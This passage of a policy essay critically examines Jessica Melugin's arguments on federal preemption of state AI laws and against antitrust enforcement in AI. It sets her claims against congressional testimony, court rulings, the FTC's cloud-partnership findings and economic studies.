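Preemption needs votes from lawmakers who support state laws, and in late 2025 some Republicans thought child safety measures could win those votes. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had helped defeat the moratorium. *Why the Trump Administration's Latest Approach to AI Deregulation is Dangerous* (2025), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes her as saying that Congress must pass a privacy framework and a law like her own Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) before it blocks state laws. Reports then suggested that a House committee might combine KOSA and preemption in one bill.

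Melugin objected in *Melugin*, a CEI press statement on a hearing about the bills. She called well-crafted preemption "critical" but said it should not come at the expense of free speech, online privacy or "the primacy of parental control".

KOSA would have given online platforms a "duty of care" to protect minors from harms such as eating disorders, depression and bullying. Melugin (2024) argued in The Washington Times that the wording was so vague that platforms would remove too much as a precaution. EFF, a digital rights group that is no ally of free-market conservatives, also calls the bill unconstitutional censorship. The objection would apply to AI if Congress put the same duty on chatbot companies. A company that could not tell which conversations might worsen a teenager's depression would be tempted to block the whole subject, even for teenagers looking for help. The privacy objection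 is related, because a company that must treat minors differently has to find out who they are and may ask everyone for identification.

Her argument about parents is weaker for chatbots. In CEI's *KOSA is a poor substitute for parenting*, she recommended screen-time limits, blocking by internet providers and monitoring apps. These tools help parents who already suspect a problem. A conversation with a chatbot is private and can look like homework. In the case Senator Hawley raised, of ChatGPT and a suicidal sixteen-year-old, a parent might have had no reason to check.

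Congress moved somewhat in her direction. McGarry (2026) reported in *Congress's Online Safety Agenda Perilously Ignores Parents* that the House committee advanced a package that included KOSA in March 2026. But the package's drafters had removed the duty of care, according to *The KIDS Act Pretends To Give Parents Power They Already Have*, a Daily Wire opinion piece opposing the package.

### What would replace the state laws

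The White House published its own legislative framework on March 20, 2026. Proskauer's *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position* reports that the White House called AI development an "inherently interstate phenomenon" and asked Congress to preempt state laws that impose "undue burdens", while letting states keep their general powers to protect children and consumers and prevent fraud. This approach to preemption is close to Melugin's position. The White House also asked for something like a shield for developers against penalties when others use their models unlawfully.

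On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the first bipartisan proposal, a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. For three years, it would block state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), it could override all three frontier laws. In exchange, large developers would have to publish safety plans, report incidents to a federal office and hire licensed auditors. LawAI called the draft a true compromise and said that everyone hates it.

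In July the two representatives introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says that the bill would bar states from imposing new duties on developers for outside auditing, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risk. The bill would also let the secretary of commerce suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding.

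These bills address the most common objection to preemption, that it would leave a gap. The 2025 moratorium would have removed state rules without replacing them. The Carnegie Endowment notes that when Congress has preempted state laws, it has usually replaced them with a federal rule. Melugin's partial answer is that general laws would still apply, but a law against fraud does not require a developer to report that it has lost control of a model. The state frontier laws require reports of serious incidents, and her advice to "address whatever problems actually materialize" depends on such reports.

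She also told the subcommittee that well-meaning state legislators act because they see that "Congress isn't moving on this". A New York state senator made the same point more angrily in the State Senate's *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States off*, writing that Congress "has done almost nothing". Melugin replied that state lawmakers probably lack the expertise to predict where AI is going, "if anyone does". But "if anyone does" applies to Congress too, and gives no reason to prefer its judgment to California's.

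Melugin said on the radio that a single federal framework would give companies clearer expectations, but she has not said what should be in it. A framework without rules would leave the gap in place, and the courts may object to it, while one with audits and emergency powers would impose the kind of federal rules she distrusts. Avoiding a patchwork is not a reason to prefer either, because a strict national rule is just as uniform as a light one. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, says a bill that regulates the largest developers would "prevent a patchwork of state regulations."

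Congress had not passed a preemption statute by the end of November 2026. In July the Federal Trade Commission had proposed a policy statement suggesting that federal law already overrides state laws like Colorado's where they conflict, and EPIC replied that the agency has no such power. Democrats will control both chambers from January, and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive, possibly alongside a federal standard. On November 19 Trahan called for "floor preemption", under which state laws that protect people more than the federal one would stand. For Melugin, that could be worse than no bill. If Congress set a 15-day deadline for incident reports as a floor, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline, and the developer with the stolen model would have to file a fourth report.

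## The case against antitrust action in AI

Melugin made her main case against antitrust action at a House Judiciary subcommittee hearing on innovation and competition in AI on April 2, 2025. Three of the four witnesses broadly agreed. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a former acting chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), argued that AI was competitive at every level from chips to applications. Joseph Coniglio, who directs antitrust policy at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), saw no reason for heavier enforcement or new antitrust laws. Melugin went further and called premature antitrust action one of the greatest threats to American competitiveness. The fourth witness, Alvaro Bedoya, the FTC commissioner whom Trump had tried to remove, disagreed with them.

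Foretek (2025) reported in *At AI Hearing, House Lawmakers Seek Regulatory Balance* that the members mostly split by party. Representative J. Luis Correa, a California Democrat, was a partial exception. He agreed that misplaced antitrust enforcement could harm AI, but thought that cutting university research, scaring away immigrants and imposing tariffs would do more damage. Melugin answered written questions from him on April 17. She testified to the same subcommittee again on January 7, 2026, at a hearing on streaming (House Judiciary Committee, *Full Stream Ahead*, 2026).

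In *Jessica Melugin Testimony before House Judiciary Subcommittee on the Administrative State*, Melugin argued that antitrust officials cannot predict a fast-moving market, that their past cases against technology companies went badly, and that start-ups need large companies as potential buyers. She therefore wanted officials to drop the "big is bad" approach that she attributed to the Biden administration and return to a standard of measurable harm to consumers. She also thought officials had little to correct because AI was already competitive.

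### IBM and Microsoft

The Justice Department sued IBM in January 1969 for monopolizing the computer business and dropped the case in January 1982, when personal computers were already changing the industry. The department won nothing in those 13 years, which supports Melugin's point that lawsuits are too slow for technology markets. But in June 1969, IBM announced that it would sell software separately from its machines, which helped an independent software industry grow. Historians disagree about how much the lawsuit influenced that decision.

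Microsoft is a weaker example for her. In 1998 the government accused it of illegally protecting its Windows monopoly, partly by obstructing Netscape's web browser. Melugin said that innovation "largely rendered the charges moot", but a federal appeals court upheld the main charge in 2001, although it threw out an order to break up the company. Computing later moved to the web and to phones, where Microsoft was less powerful. Melugin concludes from this that the case was unnecessary, but it may have helped, because under court supervision Microsoft had to be careful about using Windows to obstruct newcomers such as Google.

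Coniglio drew a more cautious lesson from the same case. In *Testimony Before the House Judiciary Committee Regarding Artificial Intelligence Trends in Innovation* (2025), he noted that the Microsoft court discussed whether monopoly power in fast-changing markets might be temporary. He thought that experience since then should make people wary of assuming markets correct themselves, and that officials should keep looking for anticompetitive conduct in AI.

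Waiting is also harder with mergers than with other conduct, because merged companies are difficult to separate later. The FTC did not sue to undo Facebook's 2012 purchase of Instagram until 2020.

### Start-ups and their buyers

Melugin told the subcommittee that many start-ups get their early money because investors expect a large company to buy them. A hypothetical investor can put $10 million into a start-up that has a 5 percent chance of reaching the stock market, which would make the stake worth $100 million, and a 20 percent chance of being bought by a large company, which would pay $40 million for the stake. The expected return is $13 million, so the investment is worth making. If officials block half of those purchases, the expected return falls to $9 million and the investor would not invest.

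The example assumes that a start-up whose sale is blocked will find no other buyer, which is often untrue. It also leaves out the effect on competition when a dominant company buys a start-up that might have become its rival. Critics call this a "killer acquisition" if the buyer then shuts the product down. Melugin thinks officials worry too much about such deals, and wrote a CEI study called *M&As Are A-Okay*.

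Chilson, who was on Melugin's side at the hearing, said that American AI start-ups raised more than $97 billion in 2024, and that at least 49 of them raised over $100 million each. That was the last full year of the merger policy Melugin called "a recipe for stifled AI growth". Money was evidently not scarce, which makes it hard to see what damage the policy did to AI, though start-ups might have raised even more under a friendlier one.

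Large companies also found ways to pay for start-ups without formally buying them. According to the ABA Journal's *Regulators set the stage for AI antitrust battles*, the FTC investigated whether Microsoft designed its $650 million deal with the start-up Inflection to avoid merger review. Inflection's chief executive and many of its employees moved to Microsoft. Such deals give investors some of the return that Melugin wants to protect, though a strict merger policy may be why companies structure them so awkwardly.

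### How competitive AI is

One of Melugin's three pieces of evidence that AI is competitive was OpenAI, a newcomer that released ChatGPT in November 2022 and still had the most-used language model in 2025, ahead of much larger companies. This proves that a newcomer could enter the market in 2022, but not that one still can. OpenAI also had a $13 billion deal with Microsoft, so its success is partly evidence in favor of the partnerships that Bedoya distrusts.

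She also cited the more than $300 billion that large technology companies planned to invest in AI in 2025, and said that "entrenched monopolists insulated from competitive pressures" do not behave this way. The spending suggests that these companies feared falling behind, but a company can dominate one market and spend its profits trying to win another. Spending on that scale also makes entry more expensive for everyone else. Investment totals can also exaggerate how many independent companies are taking part. The advocacy group Demand Progress criticized a plan announced in 2025 for Nvidia to invest $100 billion in OpenAI, which would use the money to buy Nvidia's chips.

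Her remaining evidence was open models, which developers publish for others to run and adapt. A small company can build on one without paying to train its own, and the free alternative limits what the owners of closed models can charge. But someone still has to pay for the training, and a company that publishes its models can stop releasing new ones.

Chilson had better evidence. In *The Vibrant AI Competitive Landscape* (2025), he wrote that 11 developers had produced models at the level of OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2024, and he told the subcommittee that the price of using leading models through their programming interfaces had fallen by 80 or 90 percent in a year. A court applying the consumer welfare standard would hope to see falling prices and improving quality.

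Chilson's figures are for 2024, however, and he also wrote that companies must keep investing heavily to stay competitive, which could reduce the number of leading developers. Those developers are also not fully independent of one another, because Google makes its own models and owns part of Anthropic.

Open models are also awkward for Melugin because several of their publishers are Chinese. At the hearing, Chilson named DeepSeek alongside Meta as a major publisher of open models, and another Chinese company, Moonshot, makes the open Kimi models. Some of the competitive pressure she welcomed therefore comes from the country she wants the United States to beat. An American start-up that builds on Kimi is good evidence of competition but also an example of the Chinese influence she warned the subcommittee about.

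### The European comparison

Melugin told the subcommittee that the European Union had "run this experiment for us". She said that eight of the world's ten most valuable technology companies were American and none was European. That was correct in the spring of 2025 if Tesla counts as a technology company. The other two were Taiwan's TSMC and China's Tencent.

Europe's recent digital laws cannot explain most of that gap. All eight American companies were already large before the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, took effect in 2018, and the Digital Markets Act and the AI Act came later. Coniglio's version of the argument avoids this problem because he blamed about forty years of European competition policy, which he said had protected small competitors instead of encouraging innovation. He also conceded that antitrust was "not the sole reason". European companies have also had less venture capital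 and had to sell across many languages and national legal systems. The difficulty of selling under many legal systems supports Melugin's case against a patchwork of state laws better than her case against antitrust.

Immigration is another possible cause. Correa entered into the hearing record an article reporting that immigrants had founded or co-founded 65 percent of the top American AI companies. China also complicates the comparison. Representative Jerrold Nadler, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, submitted an article that he said showed China progressing rapidly in AI despite enforcing antitrust law more strongly than the United States does.

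Melugin's argument about the GDPR and small companies has stronger support. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied the outside technology suppliers that websites use, such as advertising and analytics services. They found that websites' use of these suppliers fell by 15 percent in the week after the law took effect, and that the market became 17 percent more concentrated, with Google and Facebook gaining share. Small suppliers lost business to the largest ones, as Melugin would expect, but the GDPR is a privacy law, not a competition law. Coniglio told the subcommittee that Europe had learned from the GDPR and aimed the Digital Markets Act at large American companies to spare its own small ones. He meant this as a criticism, but it weakens the claim that European competition rules mainly burden "the little guy".

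Melugin also said that American companies had launched AI products late in Europe because they were unsure whether they could comply with the rules. Google, for example, released its chatbot Bard in the United States in March 2023 but not in the EU until that July, after questions from Ireland's privacy regulator. Apple brought its AI features to European iPhones in the spring of 2025, about five months after their American release, and had blamed the Digital Markets Act for the delay. Melugin mentioned the AI Act, but it caused neither delay. Waiting a few months is a disadvantage for users, but a small one compared with the decades-old gap in company size. Some of the delay may also have led to better privacy protection, which she leaves out of her comparison.

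### Cloud partnerships

Bedoya argued that officials should act before the large companies control what start-ups need. In *Testimony of Commissioner Alvaro M. Bedoya* (2025), he said AI developers need advanced chips, cloud computing, data and skilled people. He worried most about cloud computing, which lets developers rent chips they cannot afford to buy.

An FTC staff report of January 2025 examined three partnerships: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google with Anthropic. The cloud companies received large ownership stakes, a share of revenue, and varying rights to be consulted or to exercise control. The developers had to spend much of the investment on their partner's cloud services. Bedoya feared that these partnerships would change how a cloud company treats its other customers. If Amazon rents scarce chips to a start-up that competes with Anthropic, it earns the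 rent but may reduce the value of its stake in Anthropic, so it could gain by charging the start-up more or turning it away.

He supported this with internal documents from cloud companies. In one, a company complained that a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of scarce chips. In another, a company described a growing number of start-ups it could not serve because they needed chips in short bursts and could not sign long contracts. The documents are good evidence of a shortage, but weaker evidence that the partnerships caused it. A cloud company with too few chips would probably favor large customers on long contracts even if it owned no stake in them. To prove Bedoya's theory, an investigator would need to find that partners got better terms than other customers buying similar amounts.

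Coniglio replied that such worries were "very premature", because cloud companies compete hard with each other and their investments give AI start-ups patient capital. Chilson's figures partly support him. Amazon's share of the cloud market had slipped from 33 to 30 percent, and smaller providers such as CoreWeave were growing. However, the three largest cloud companies had all bought stakes in leading AI developers. A start-up that thought Amazon was favoring Anthropic could go to Google or Microsoft, but Google also owned part of Anthropic, and Microsoft had a stake in OpenAI.

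Melugin objected even to investigating AI companies. In 2024, federal agencies agreed that the Justice Department would examine Nvidia and the FTC would examine Microsoft and OpenAI. She responded in the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *AI antitrust investigations go against U.S. innovation* that regulators "continue to hobble this country in the race for global AI dominance". Investigations take time and require companies to spend money on lawyers, but she also advises judging cases on economic evidence, which officials must first collect. The inquiry into Microsoft continued after the change of president, and ITIF complained in *Antitrust and AI Key Takeaways from My Congressional Testimony* (2025) that Trump's FTC seemed to be "doubling down" on it.

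### Nvidia and Arm

Bedoya's favorite example of useful enforcement was the FTC's challenge to Nvidia's purchase of Arm, a British company that designs chips and licenses the designs to others. The companies agreed to the $40 billion deal in 2020, the FTC sued in 2021, and they abandoned the deal in early 2022. Bedoya told the subcommittee that Arm was worth $114 billion on the morning of the hearing, and he presented the increase as the result of letting the market develop.

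The comparison does not show this. Arm's value almost tripled, but investors were paying far more for chip companies generally, and Nvidia's share price rose about ninefold over the same period. Nvidia had offered to pay for Arm partly in Nvidia shares, worth $21.5 billion when the companies announced the deal. Those shares alone would have been worth about $195 billion by the day of the hearing, so Arm's owner would have done better if the merger had gone through.

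A company's share price is also a poor measure of competition, since investors may value a monopoly highly. The FTC sued because it feared Nvidia would use Arm's designs against rival chipmakers that depended on them. Better evidence would be products that those rivals could not have built with Nvidia in control. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all now design data center chips based on Arm's technology, which fits the FTC's theory, but nobody knows what licenses Nvidia would have offered them. The Arm story and Melugin's story about Blockbuster share a weakness, because both witnesses knew what had happened after officials intervened but had to guess what would have happened otherwise.

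### Price fixing by algorithm

Melugin is right that price fixing remains illegal when companies use an algorithm to do it. American law forbids competitors to agree on prices, whatever tool they use. But software can help companies keep prices high without an obvious agreement.

The Justice Department's case against RealPage, which sells rent-setting software to landlords, is an example. According to Bedoya, the government alleged that some landlords had called each other to coordinate, and that landlords also shared information through a common pool of data, which the software used to recommend rents. Landlords could then say they had never spoken to one another. Representative Becca Balint, a Vermont Democrat, said such pricing had raised some rents by more than $800 over a year.

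If landlords knowingly give private data to the same company and follow its recommendations, a court may well find an agreement. An agreement is harder to find if the landlords use separate software and share no data. Each program could still learn from experience that rivals quickly match any rent cut, so cutting rent loses money without gaining tenants. Rents would then stay high without any agreement. Coniglio raised this possibility in his own testimony, noting that it might "avoid antitrust scrutiny".

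RealPage settled with the Justice Department in November 2025, accepting limits on its use of competitors' private data but admitting no wrongdoing. Melugin can fairly cite this as an example of existing law dealing with a new technology. But a settlement sets no precedent for other companies, and the harder case of separate programs remains unresolved.

Personalized pricing is a different practice, in which one seller charges customers different prices based on their personal data. CEI lists among Melugin's work comments responding to the *Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing*, which the agency published in August 2026. AI can help a seller estimate what each customer will pay, but the proposal is about the use of personal data, regardless of what software analyzes it. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that the agency could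 not ban the practice in all circumstances, but that sellers who fail to disclose it may be breaking existing law.

### Antitrust and the race with China

In the July 2025 Civitas Outlook article, Melugin wrote that large technology companies would spend $320 billion on AI that year, and that much of the money came from the advertising businesses the government was challenging in court. The FTC wanted Meta to sell Instagram and WhatsApp, and the Justice Department wanted Google to sell its Chrome browser and parts of its advertising business. Melugin argued that if the government won, it would cut off the money behind America's lead over China.

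Melugin cited a forecast that Instagram would earn $32 billion in American advertising revenue in 2025, just over half of Meta's American total. But she was wrong to suggest that a forced sale would leave that income "litigated out of existence". Instagram would still sell advertisements under a new owner, and Meta or its shareholders would receive something of value in return. The new owner might spend less on AI, so total investment could fall, but by much less than $32 billion.

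Her explanation of how AI spending is funded also weakens her April testimony. She told Congress then that heavy AI spending was not the behavior of entrenched monopolists. In July, she traced much of the money to search and advertising, where courts had found that Google held illegal monopolies. She thinks those rulings were mistaken, but if they were right, monopoly profits were helping to pay for the investment she had offered as evidence of competition.

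The article is also hard to reconcile with the consumer welfare standard. At the 2026 hearing, according to Americans for Tax Reform's *Chairmen Jim Jordan and Scott Fitzgerald Champion Sensible Antitrust Standard*, Melugin said that "antitrust cannot serve two masters". An official who spared a company because it was useful in beating China would be using antitrust for a goal other than consumer welfare, which is what she criticized Biden's officials for doing. Her separate argument that the cases were bad on their merits does not depend on China.

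Trump's officials shared Melugin's aim but disagreed with her conclusion. In August 2025, the administration dropped Biden's order on competition. Senator Amy Klobuchar told Axios (2025) that this would raise prices and reduce innovation. But the administration continued the antitrust cases against Meta and Google. Gail Slater, then head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued in *Assistant Attorney General Gail Slater Delivers Remarks 52nd Annual Conference* that keeping markets open to competition would help America lead in AI.

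In November 2025, Judge James Boasberg ruled that the FTC had not proved that Meta currently held a monopoly, since its apps competed with TikTok and YouTube. Melugin had made much the same point in July. The FTC appealed the ruling.

In the Google search case, Judge Amit Mehta refused in September 2025 to order the sale of Chrome, partly because AI chatbots had begun to compete with search engines. He banned exclusive contracts and ordered Google to share some search data with rivals, but let it keep paying Apple and others to feature its search engine. Google was still one of the leading AI developers a year later, but the penalty was much milder than the one Melugin feared, so its position does not show whether losing Chrome would have hurt its AI work.
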